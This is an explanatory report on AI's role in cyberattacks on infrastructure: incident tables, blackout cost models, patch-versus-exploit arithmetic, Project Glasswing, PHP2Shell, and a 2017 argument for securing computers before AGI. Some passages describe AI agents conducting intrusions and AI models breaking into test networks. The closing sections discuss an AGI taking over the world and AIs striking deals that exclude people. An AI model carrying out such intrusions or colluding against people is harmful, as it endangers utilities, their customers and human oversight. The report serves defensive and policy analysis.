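| About 30 companies and agencies, September 2025 | 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Chose targets and approved key steps | A handful of break-ins and stolen data | Anthropic |
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | Wrote tools, identified the industrial server and tried passwords | Directed the intrusion | Office network breached, no evidence of entry to OT | Dragos |
| Governments and at least seven energy companies, July 2026 | Up to eight agents carried out the intrusions | Built the system, other involvement unclear | Stolen data and passwords | CBINEWS |
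| Over 100 US water systems, July 2026 | No evidence of AI | Locked out operators and disconnected PLCs | Boil-water notices and manual operation | CISA, through TechRadar |
| British power plant, around July 2026 | No evidence of AI | Broke in, details unknown | Reported four-day shutdown, no wider effect on supply | The Telegraph, through Sabin |
| Siemens PLCs in the US, August 2026 | Wrote scripts | Searched for exposed PLCs and used the scripts | Reconnaissance, no reported outage | NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA |
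| Mainly French websites, November 2026 | Turned patches into exploits and launched them | Built the system and chose targets | Hacked websites and stolen data | Google, with details from YAC News |

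## How much damage could a cyberattack on infrastructure do, and how long would it last?

In the best-documented cyberattacks on power grids, customers got electricity back within hours. Attacks on office computers have cost far more, and companies have needed days or weeks to recover. No publicly documented cyberattack has blacked out a region for weeks, so estimates of the damage from such an attack come from models. The estimated cost of a huge American blackout is hundreds of billions of dollars, or about $1 trillion in the worst case.

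### Five outages

On December 23, 2015, attackers took remote control of equipment at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and disconnected substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that the attackers struck all three companies within 30 minutes. They erased computers and ruined communication devices to slow repairs. Staff restored service within several hours by switching to manual operation, but the companies were still operating under constraints two months later. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the national power system as low, because the outages were short and affected a very small share of Ukraine's electricity users.

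A year later, attackers shut down one transmission substation outside Kyiv. The outage cut the city's electricity consumption by about a fifth, according to CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research center. Slowik (2018) reports that the utility switched to manual operation and began restoring power in 30 minutes. The outage ended after 72 minutes. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) explains that recovery was easier than in 2015 because the attackers had deactivated the substation's control devices but not permanently disabled them.

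The attackers may have wanted to do much more damage. Dragos later concluded that they meant the blackout as a first step, and that they also tried, unsuccessfully, to disable protective relays so that equipment might be physically destroyed. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* estimated that even if attackers used the same malware at several sites, the outages would last hours or a few days, not weeks.

The NotPetya worm of June 2017 did no known damage to industrial machinery, but it was far more expensive. Russian military intelligence released it through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days. Maersk's shipping volume fell by only 20% because staff handled the rest by hand.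 The drug maker Merck could not fill some vaccine orders and lost about $670 million. Together, the eight companies in the study reported losses of about $1.8 billion. Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats a common estimate of $10 billion for the total damage.

In May 2021, criminals seeking only a ransom locked computers at Colonial Pipeline, which delivers about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline to contain the attack, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Cyberattack halts fuel movement on Colonial petroleum pipeline*. Fortune (2021) reported that the company restarted a large part manually after three days, and the Department of Energy's *Colonial Pipeline Cyber Incident* dates the full restart to May 13, six days after the shutdown. Hulsey (2021) reports that the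 attackers needed only one compromised password, and that panic buying emptied 16,000 filling stations. Much of the disruption to the region's fuel supply therefore came from the company's caution and the public's reaction.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security software company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. This was an accident, but it is a clear example of many machines failing at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed could not start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. CrowdStrike said that more than 97% of affected systems were running again six days later. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

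| Event | What failed | Duration | Reported cost | Means of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power for about 225,000 customers | Several hours | – | Manual operation |
| Kyiv, 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity consumption | 72 minutes | – | Manual operation |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Office computers worldwide, including 49,000 at Maersk | Ten days at Maersk, over six weeks at a FedEx subsidiary | About $10 billion | Reinstalling computers and working by hand |
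| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A pipeline carrying 45% of East Coast fuel | Six days | $4.4 million ransom, according to BlueDot Impact, plus lost business | Partial manual operation, then a restart |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | About a week for most | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Repairing computers individually |

### What separates hours from months?

Manual operation made the biggest difference in Ukraine. A substation's circuit breakers still work when the control-room computers don't, so staff can restore power before anyone repairs the computers. Paper partly replaced the computers at Maersk, but it can be slow. FedEx's European subsidiary was still using manual processes six weeks after NotPetya, and its customers were waiting longer than usual for deliveries and invoices.

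Backups determine how quickly a company can rebuild its computers. Maersk nearly lost the records that control who may log in to its network. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that the company kept about 150 copies, all connected to one another, and that NotPetya erased every copy it reached. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. An intruder who can reach a backup from the main network may destroy it along with the original.

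Physical damage takes longest to repair. A utility can reinstall software in days, but it may have to wait for a manufacturer to build a replacement for a large generator. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a study of a hypothetical attack on the American grid, assumes that damaged generators would be out of service for 3.5 to 5.5 months on average. Customers would get power back much sooner, because the grid has other generators. Broken equipment causes an outage of months only if attackers destroy more than spare capacity can replace, or if customers depend on one particular machine.

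Repairs also take longer when they depend on whatever has failed. In 2015, the attackers scheduled the backup power supplies of some Ukrainian servers to switch off, and flooded a call center so that customers could not report outages. A nationwide blackout would slow repairs by itself. Most large power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers have to begin with the few that can start alone and reconnect the rest in stages. They need working telephones or radios to coordinate this.

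### How failure spreads between systems

The Lloyd's study describes how a long blackout would affect other services. Telephone lines would be overloaded almost at once. Mobile networks would work for several hours, until their batteries ran down and their generators ran out of fuel. Shops could not take card payments, and few cash machines would work. Water pumps would stop, and sewage plants would spill waste into the water supply. Filling stations would close, making it harder to refuel the generators that power hospitals and telephone exchanges. Without communications, emergency agencies would struggle to learn which areas needed help first, so the blackout would last longer.

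Parts of the sequence in the Lloyd's scenario have happened. In August 2003, an accidental failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Water pumps stopped in Cleveland and Detroit, and officials told residents to boil their water. Most people had electricity again within two days, before many of the scenario's later effects could develop.

NotPetya is a rare case in which researchers have measured how far the losses from a cyberattack spread. Crosignani and colleagues compared customers of the companies it hit with similar firms, and estimated that those customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the companies themselves. But they found no significant losses among the customers' own customers, or among the suppliers of the companies that were hit.

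That is reassuring about shipping and manufacturing, but less so about power and water. The losses fell mostly on customers with few alternative suppliers. A factory can often find another shipping company, but most homes have only one electricity network and one water utility.

### The Lloyd's blackout scenario

Lloyd's, the London insurance market, produced its scenario with the University of Cambridge. In it, an unidentified group hires programmers to put malware in the control rooms of American power stations. The malware infects more than 100 sites, but protective equipment makes the attack impossible at 57% of them. Some power companies notice unusual traffic and don't tell one another. After months of waiting, the attackers choose a day in July, when demand is high, and damage 50 generators.

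Those 50 generators are only about 7% of the region's 676 large ones. Their sudden loss destabilizes the grid, and undamaged generators disconnect to avoid damage. The blackout reaches 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Engineers restore power to about half the area in three days, but some owners leave working generators off because they don't yet know what destroyed the others.

| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90% have power | Average time without power | Direct business losses | Lost economic output over five years |
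|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 2 weeks | 3.8 days | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| Slower recovery | 50 | 3 weeks | 8.1 days | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 13.8 days | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The first two versions have the same number of broken generators, yet the second costs more than twice as much, so the speed of recovery matters at least as much as the number of machines an attacker can destroy.

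The calculation of the total is fairly simple at first. The affected region has 29.5% of the American population, and Lloyd's assumes that consumption and labor productivity there fall by half during the outage. Spread over a 91-day quarter, the standard version reduces both nationally by

0.295 × 0.5 × 3.78 / 91 = 0.6%

Lloyd's then assumes that exports from the region stop and that market confidence drops by 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version, and uses an economic model to estimate the lost output. Nobody has observed how a month-long blackout would affect confidence in the American economy, so the trillion-dollar figure depends on a guess. The $61 billion figure for direct losses is more reliable, and it is less than the roughly $96 billion that ordinary power interruptions cost the country each year, by an estimate in the same study.

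The Lloyd's scenario is far beyond anything attackers have done. Its standard version comes to about 350 million person-days without power, which is the number of people affected multiplied by the days each spends without power. The 2015 attack in Ukraine caused about 140,000 person-days, or about 1/2,500 as many, if each customer represented 2.5 people and every outage lasted six hours. Lloyd's calls its scenario improbable and says it is not a prediction, but it judged the chance to be within the 1-in-200-year level of risk that insurers are expected to withstand.

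The economic totals are also a poor measure of the human harm because they put no value on the lives lost. The scenario includes deaths from heat in nursing homes, failed hospital generators and a chemical leak that sickens 10,000 people.

Later models cover different attacks. In 2019, a group that included Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers estimated that ransomware spreading worldwide by email would cause losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. In 2023, Lloyd's and Cambridge estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world $3.5 trillion of output over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. The American share is close to the extreme blackout's total, but this is weak confirmation because many of the same people produced both estimates and could have made the same mistakes. A more useful point of agreement between the models is that an attack is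 expensive when it causes a long interruption to a service that few businesses can replace. NotPetya cost $10 billion mainly because it reached so many companies.

### Is lasting damage unlikely?

Skeptics can point to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Many observers expected Russia to black out the country with a cyberattack, but the Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, notes that this "kill strike" never came.

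*The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) argues that attackers want speed, intensity (a large effect) and control over what happens, but that improving one tends to worsen the others. The Ukrainian attacks fit this well. In 2015, the attackers kept control but needed months of preparation to cause an outage of a few hours. In 2016, they tried to cause physical damage and failed. NotPetya was fast and destructive but spread far beyond Ukraine.

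The theory describes a tendency, with exceptions. Maschmeyer (2024) still considers most cyber operations in the war strategically unimportant, but names four that mattered, including sabotage of the power grid in 2022 and a "catastrophic" outage in 2023 at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Some of Kyivstar's about 24 million customers had no service for days. A reply in Lawfare accepts much of Maschmeyer's theory but argues that it overestimates the importance of subversion, or turning an enemy's own systems against it.

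The skeptics' evidence comes from attacks that people carried out, and a reliance on human labor may have limited the damage. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that cyberattacks have been weak because analysts can study only so many targets and teams can run only so many operations at once. Two of the five researchers work at a company that builds AI hacking agents, so they have a commercial reason to think such agents are important. But the limits the paper describes are real, and they separately affect how skilled attacks are and how many can be carried out.

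Motive is a third limit. Disasters have been rare partly because some attackers who could have done more harm chose not to, and the best evidence for this comes from Iran. Bahrami and colleagues list attacks there that they attribute to Israel. One disabled about 80% of Iran's more than 4,300 filling stations in October 2021, and another disabled about 70% in December 2023, after Iran had had two years to improve its defenses. In June 2022, attackers caused a spill of molten steel and a fire at a steel mill, one of the few known cases of physical destruction by a cyberattack. They first checked the factory's cameras to make sure nobody was on the floor. In the filling station attacks, they warned emergency services and deliberately spared some sites.

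AI's most direct effect is to let a small team attack many more targets, using agents that break into networks as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test. AI also supplies some of the skill that attackers lack, but pushing a simulated tank past a limit, as GPT 5.5 did, is much easier than destroying a generator whose protective relays still work. AI does not give a government a reason to black out its enemy or make it less afraid of retaliation, but it could give the necessary skill to people who already have a motive, such as a terrorist group that could never have hired the team behind the Ukrainian attacks.

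More attacks could also weaken the argument that cyberattacks are easy to reverse, because a shortage can last even when each outage is temporary. Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If attackers disable 10 water plants a day and each takes three days to restore, about 30 are out of service at any time while the campaign continues. If AI lets them disable 100 a day, the number rises to 300, and probably higher, because the plants would compete for the same repair specialists. To sustain this, the attackers would need new targets or a way back into plants they had already hit, and a plant that has just recovered is likely to have changed its passwords and disconnected its controllers from the internet.

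## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

AI has made software vulnerabilities much easier to find, but people still need weeks or months to fix many of them. This delay probably favors attackers for now. In the long run, defenders should gain more than attackers wherever a well-funded company can fix its software and update every copy, as with a web browser. Owners of equipment that nobody patches may never benefit.

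The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources needed to attack successfully, relative to the amount needed to prevent or contain the attack. It can favor defenders in one kind of system and attackers in another, so an answer for browsers may not hold for pump controllers.

### How more searching can help each side in turn

A software company starts with large advantages over anyone who attacks its product. It has the source code, while an attacker may have only the finished program. It can search for flaws before release, when no customer is exposed to them. When it finds one, a single patch can remove the flaw from every copy.

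But an attacker may need only one way in. A company that fixes 99 serious flaws can still have its data stolen through the hundredth. And when a company releases a patch, its customers may install it late or never.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of land invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, increases in investment favored attackers when investment was low and defenders when it was high. Garfinkel and Dafoe's article for War on the Rocks, a website about security policy, explains that extra searching at first mostly helps attackers find flaws the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds every flaw that anyone could find, leaving attackers none to exploit.

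A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a program has n flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender fixes everything it finds. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

E = n × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the attacker finds a flaw, and 1 − p is the chance that the defender misses it. If the program has 100 flaws, E is 9 when p is 10%. It peaks at 25 when p is 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and to about 1 at 99%.

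However, an attacker may need only one flaw. When p is 99%, the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw. Getting that chance below 10% requires a p of about 99.9%, so defenders have to search almost perfectly before they are safe.

They also have to fix what they find. If the defender fixes only a share f of the flaws it finds, the formula becomes

E = n × p × (1 − fp)

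When f is one half or less, E never falls as p rises. If defenders fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, more searching by both sides leaves attackers with more flaws to use, and the phase that favors defenders never arrives. The calculation assumes that both sides search equally well, and a defender with a better model or a head start would do better. Even so, AI that only finds flaws may not help defenders much unless they also have people or machines that can repair them.

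### The race between patches and exploits

A patch protects a machine only after the owner installs it, and attackers can study the patch to learn which flaw it removes. Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every T days. The share still unpatched after t days is

U(t) = 2^(−t/T)

If T is 30 days, an exploit that is ready after 30 days meets 50% of the machines unpatched, and one that is ready after a day meets about 98%. The average machine is then exposed to a working exploit for (T/ln 2) × 2^(−t/T) days, where t is the day the exploit is ready:

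| Half the machines patched every | Unpatched after 30 days | Unpatched after 1 day | Average exposure, 30-day exploit | Average exposure, 1-day exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5% | 91% | 0.5 days | 9 days |
| 30 days | 50% | 98% | 22 days | 42 days |
| 180 days | 89% | 99.6% | 231 days | 259 days |

Faster exploits raise exposure most, proportionally, for organizations that patch promptly. When exploits took a month to develop, a company that patched half of its remaining vulnerable machines each week was nearly safe. If an exploit takes one day, that company's exposure is about 18 times higher. For a plant that needs 180 days to patch half its machines, exposure rises by only 12%, because the plant was already exposed for most of the year.

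Attackers sometimes try to exploit a flaw before a patch is available. In October 2026, someone tried to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, four days before the fixes came out. Another PHP flaw became public on October 23, and on November 19 Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the patch was still on its way. Attackers therefore had at least 27 days before an official fix was available.

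AI shortens the time attackers need to reverse-engineer a new patch. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Mythos Preview can write exploits for known flaws without human help, and that Anthropic therefore urged companies to install updates faster. The automated system that Google found in November did this work for an attacker.

Writing the patch takes time too. By May 2026, serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Researchers customarily publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. This delay protects users much less when a model can work out the flaw from the patch.

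OT owners take longer to install a patch because they have to test it and wait for a planned outage. Cybersecurity Dive reports that infrastructure operators often struggle to test patches on their highly customized equipment, if they can patch it at all. The 180-day row therefore fits many plants better than the seven-day row, and a plant that never installs the patch stays exposed until it replaces the machine.

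### Can AI fix flaws as well as find them?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. In the final, teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

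These totals pool the work of seven systems, so a company that ran only one would probably have found fewer flaws. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. But the systems also found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams then found 83 more in over 30 projects, including Android and Linux, by March 2026. These discoveries are better evidence of the systems' practical value than the contest score.

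Computing costs defenders $152 per task, which is too little to hold them back. GPT-6.2 Astra's intrusions into AISI's hardest simulated network cost about the same, but a patch can protect every user of a program, while an intrusion gets the attacker into one network.

In April 2026, Anthropic began a much larger effort called Project Glasswing. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 partner organizations so they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

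Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software itself. Anthropic (2026) published these figures for November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, without the outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, which is less than 2% of everything the models had found.

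The 12% is far below the half that the formula requires, but it makes the situation look worse than it is. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic can miss a patch that a maintainer releases quietly. The flaws also vary in importance, and maintainers may reasonably ignore some.

However, Anthropic admits that it has a backlog of many flaws it has confirmed but not yet reported. Outside review limits how quickly it can report them, and some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed time to write patches. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, warns that attackers may find and exploit the same flaws before Anthropic reports them.

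VulnCheck's Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Project Glasswing's public records nearly five months into the program. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger showed only 202, fewer than the 245 withdrawn findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, criticizes Anthropic for withholding details and disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws.

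These objections are good reasons to distrust the largest totals, but they don't undermine the finding that AI discovers real flaws in bulk, which Garrity accepts. Patching also lags far behind discovery, by the dashboard's own figures. In the roughly two months after Garrity's count, the number of possible flaws grew by 11,813 and the number of patches by 208, or about 57 new possible flaws for each patch.

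Companies that repair their own code do much better than open-source projects. Anthropic's customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that these businesses were fixing their own software, while open-source patches usually depend on volunteers. AI can write many of the patches, but someone has to check that a change doesn't break anything, and the maintainers of widely used software have many users to consider.

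### PHP2Shell

PHP runs on about 70% of websites, so a serious flaw in it could give attackers a way into much of the internet. An outside audit found one of the two PHP2Shell flaws in 2024, but nobody knew then how to use it to take over a server. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the small PHP security team worried that each possible fix would break other software or create new problems. Work on a patch stopped and restarted for months.

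In 2026, the security company Calif audited PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI program. Calif soon asked for an urgent meeting because it had a working exploit, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the advance partly to AI.

Maintainers had known about one flaw for two years and had not fixed it, partly because it seemed impossible to exploit. The audit produced a working exploit, which showed that it wasn't. AI that can separate dangerous flaws from harmless ones may help overloaded maintainers more than AI that reports thousands of both.

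The PHP team planned to release the patches on October 21 and gave them to large web hosts in advance, but word leaked before then. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release, either to install the patches or as a precaution. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, under the right conditions, an attacker could run code on a server without logging in.

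Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected the reports of attacks as they appeared:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to use the exploit |
| October 21, 02:00 UTC | Amazon sees the first of several further exploits, 12 hours before the planned release |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches |
| October 24 | An attacker successfully runs code on another researcher's decoy server |
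| October 25 | The security company Dream finds evidence that attackers had taken over 25 real servers |

Amazon could not tell how the first attacker learned of the flaws. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Dream described the attack on the 25 servers as an apparently Chinese campaign that used AI, and one of the victims was connected to the US government. So the damage went beyond decoys, but nobody has reported the mass takeover of websites that many people feared.

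Accounts differ on how much exploitation there was. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, describes mass activity soon after the release, while the security company Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts. Most of the activity may have come from exploits that didn't work. Sanabria, a security analyst, wrote in late October that all the public exploits he knew of failed, although Calif and another company had private ones that worked.

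Accounts also differ on whether the secrecy worked. Barnes says the embargo was broken, while Whittaker thinks it largely held and probably prevented many break-ins. Both can be right if people learned that serious flaws existed but few learned how to exploit them.

The calm was partly luck, because the exploit needs precise conditions in a server's memory. Other visitors' requests disturb those conditions, so the exploit works better on a quiet test machine than on a busy website. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The quiet week can't settle this, since prompt patching and a difficult exploit would each have produced it. Defenders also had to decide how to respond before they knew how difficult the exploit would be. If it had worked reliably on busy servers, the leak would have given attackers days to take over sites whose owners had no patch.

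PHP2Shell therefore supports both sides of the argument. AI-assisted defenders apparently understood the danger before most attackers did, and hosting companies could protect many websites at once. But at least one attacker was ready before the public had a patch, and many servers still ran outdated versions. The October release covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, and earlier versions are probably vulnerable too, because the flaws were more than a decade old. Anyone still running them has to upgrade, which can break a website's existing code.

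### Can a program run out of flaws?

Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run argument assumes that defenders can eventually find every flaw. Firefox, Mozilla's web browser, offers a rough test of this assumption. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of such flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested a better model, Mythos Preview, and fixed 271 more flaws, so the first search had not come close to finding them all.

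The two searches may have differed in length and in the code they covered, so the jump doesn't measure the models' relative skill exactly. Still, it is good evidence that a search can stop finding flaws because the model has reached its limit, even though many flaws remain. An attacker with next year's model could find what this year's model missed. The defender can use that model too, but it only helps if they run it and install the patches before an attacker exploits the flaws.

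PHP is a similar case in which fixing one mistake may not have removed the weakness in the design behind it. A third flaw became public two days after the October patches. Sanabria heard that it was less of a concern, but Arghire's (2026) November 23 report, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes it as another flaw that lets an attacker run code on a server. Arghire also reported that a flaw, possibly the same one, had reopened the route that the earlier fixes were meant to close.

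Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain in a program by comparing independent searches. If two searches each find 100 flaws and 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 that such searches can find, but if only five are the same, it probably has about 2,000. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and notes that researchers increasingly report the same AI-discovered flaws. This overlap is a hopeful sign that the supply is limited. But similar models may find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which would make the remaining supply look smaller than it is.

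Most programs also keep changing, so developers keep adding flaws. If they add 10 flaws each month and remove 20% of the existing ones, the total settles at 50, because 20% of 50 is 10. If AI lets them remove 50% each month, the total settles at 20. It reaches zero only if they stop adding flaws. Testing each version with AI before release would reduce the number they add, but AI could also increase that number by helping people write much more code.

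Searching alone probably won't remove every flaw from a maintained program, though the remaining ones could become rare and hard to find. That would still be a large gain, since a criminal who needs a month and an expensive model for each exploit will attack fewer victims. Replacing unsafe code altogether could remove whole classes of flaws, which searching can't guarantee.

Attackers could also target people. At a roundtable of about 50 experts in July 2025, several participants expected that AI would make software harder to exploit and that attackers would rely more on deception, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). Software patches don't stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing impostor, or a utility from keeping a default password.

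### From the transition to the long run

Most participants at the roundtable thought that AI had not yet changed the fundamental balance, because attackers were still making plenty of money with old methods. They met nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so their view of what the models can do is out of date. Their view of what holds defenders back is less dated. They blamed too many alerts, compliance rules and the cost of fitting new tools into old systems more than any limit of the technology. These problems slow the response to a flaw even when a model finds it quickly.

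How long attackers keep their advantage therefore depends on the organization. Mozilla has paid engineers and can send an updated browser to its users, so the advantage might last months. The PHP Foundation has far less money for its size. Whittaker reports that it receives a growing number of bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the foundation now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security. More money would probably shorten the delay, but the fixes would still have to reach millions of separately managed servers.

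Abandoned devices are the hardest case for defenders. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, some of it 12 years old. He considers these low-risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. That is a sensible way to decide what to patch first, but utilities that left PLCs open to the internet don't meet his condition.

Industrial devices have the same problem because their makers reuse open-source software. Anthropic's published findings include a serious flaw in open62541, free software that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. After the maintainers fix such a flaw, each manufacturer that uses the software in a product has to prepare its own update, and each plant has to install it. Attackers can learn about the flaw from the public fix long before plants install the updates, so better flaw-finding can make those plants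 less safe for years.

DARPA has introduced the contest teams to infrastructure operators, with mixed results. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which came third, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators. Some operators thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. A medical device project by Trail of Bits, the runner-up, fixed many vulnerabilities because hospitals and their suppliers cooperated.

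The technology is also less mature for such devices. A manufacturer may supply only the machine code, which AI has more trouble reading than source code. This slows attackers too, but defenders lose the advantage of having the source. If nobody will write or install a patch, f in the formula is zero and E is n × p, so every improvement in searching adds to what attackers can use.

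## Why might cybersecurity have to come before other safeguards?

Old controllers and routers that nobody patches become less safe as AI gets better at finding flaws. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that most of the world's software has a deeper problem, a basic design that makes it impossible to secure. They expected attackers to use software that finds new flaws by itself, and thought existing designs would not survive it. They wanted people to start replacing these designs before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as AI that exceeds human intelligence in all intellectual tasks.

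Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies the benefits and dangers of future technologies. Miller worked on computer security at Google. Their paper with Duettmann also covers nanotechnology that would build objects with atomic precision, which they thought was decades away. They presented their ideas as options to investigate rather than as a complete policy.

### The argument in five premises

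The paper develops its case for security over several chapters. In order, the premises are:

1. An AGI could do everything that today's hackers can do, and more. A world that is safe from attacks by AGI is therefore already safe from cyberattacks.
2. Knowledge of how to build AGI will spread, and someone will release one. Only rules enforced by other computer systems will then limit what it does, and those rules are only as sound as the computers enforcing them.
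3. Finding a small laboratory that makes biological or nanotechnological weapons requires very close monitoring. Doing this without mass surveillance requires trustworthy computers.
4. A mathematical proof of security holds however intelligent the attacker is. People can therefore build proven systems now, and these will remain secure after AGI arrives.
5. Organizations adopt secure systems slowly, so the work has to start before the danger arrives.

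Peterson and colleagues conclude that their proposals for reducing these risks cannot succeed without trustworthy cybersecurity.

The monitoring proposal is the least familiar part. Satellites can help inspectors find a nuclear weapons program, but a few people in a small room could develop a biological weapon. Peterson and colleagues reject one-way surveillance by the state because it tends to lead to abuse. They also see a serious drawback in letting citizens watch the government in return, because this would destroy privacy. They prefer a network of automatic monitors that shows nothing to anyone unless it detects a warning sign everyone agreed on in advance.

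William Binney, then a senior official at the US National Security Agency (NSA), started an early version called Thinthread. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The program ended just before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and a similar system without those protections eventually replaced it.

An intruder in such a network could read everyone's private data or hide a weapons laboratory from inspectors, so the network clearly needs trustworthy computers. But Thinthread's history suggests that a government must also want the privacy protections and keep them after a frightening attack.

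### Many AIs checking one another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worried that one AGI might suddenly pull ahead of all others and take over the world, so its designers would have to give it the right goals beforehand. Peterson and colleagues objected that humanity's safety would then depend on answering philosophical questions that people have disputed for thousands of years. They compared the approach to searching for a benevolent dictator.

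They proposed that many AIs should serve different people and different goals, with none powerful enough to dominate. In their view, civilization is already a superintelligence, made up of people, institutions and machines that make requests of one another. Both sides usually benefit from a request because either can refuse. To control powerful members, they would follow the US Constitution, whose designers divided power between institutions so that each could block the others' worst actions.

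This plan makes security unusually important. An AI can refuse a harmful request only if it controls its own computers, and an AI that can break into its rivals' machines does not need to bargain with them. Someone who expects a single, well-designed AGI to take charge could hope that it would fix the world's software afterward, though the laboratory building it would still need good security. So how early security has to come depends partly on which future people are planning for.

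The plan relies on a balance of power, which needs time to form, yet Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap to AGI is more likely than a gradual one. They reply that anyone able to choose the first AGI's goals should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread the technology widely instead. A single laboratory might be able to choose an AGI's goals, but a lasting balance of power would need rival companies and governments to cooperate.

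AIs could also make deals with one another that leave people out, and secure computers wouldn't prevent this. The paper partly anticipates this problem by proposing that every living person get an equal share of the unclaimed resources in space, so that people would still have something to trade once their labor had little value.

### Growing a secure system inside an insecure one

According to Peterson and colleagues, researchers had worked out most of the techniques for building secure computers by the 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the resources it has been explicitly given. The main obstacle to using these techniques is that companies have built software worth trillions of dollars on other designs, and nobody can replace it all.

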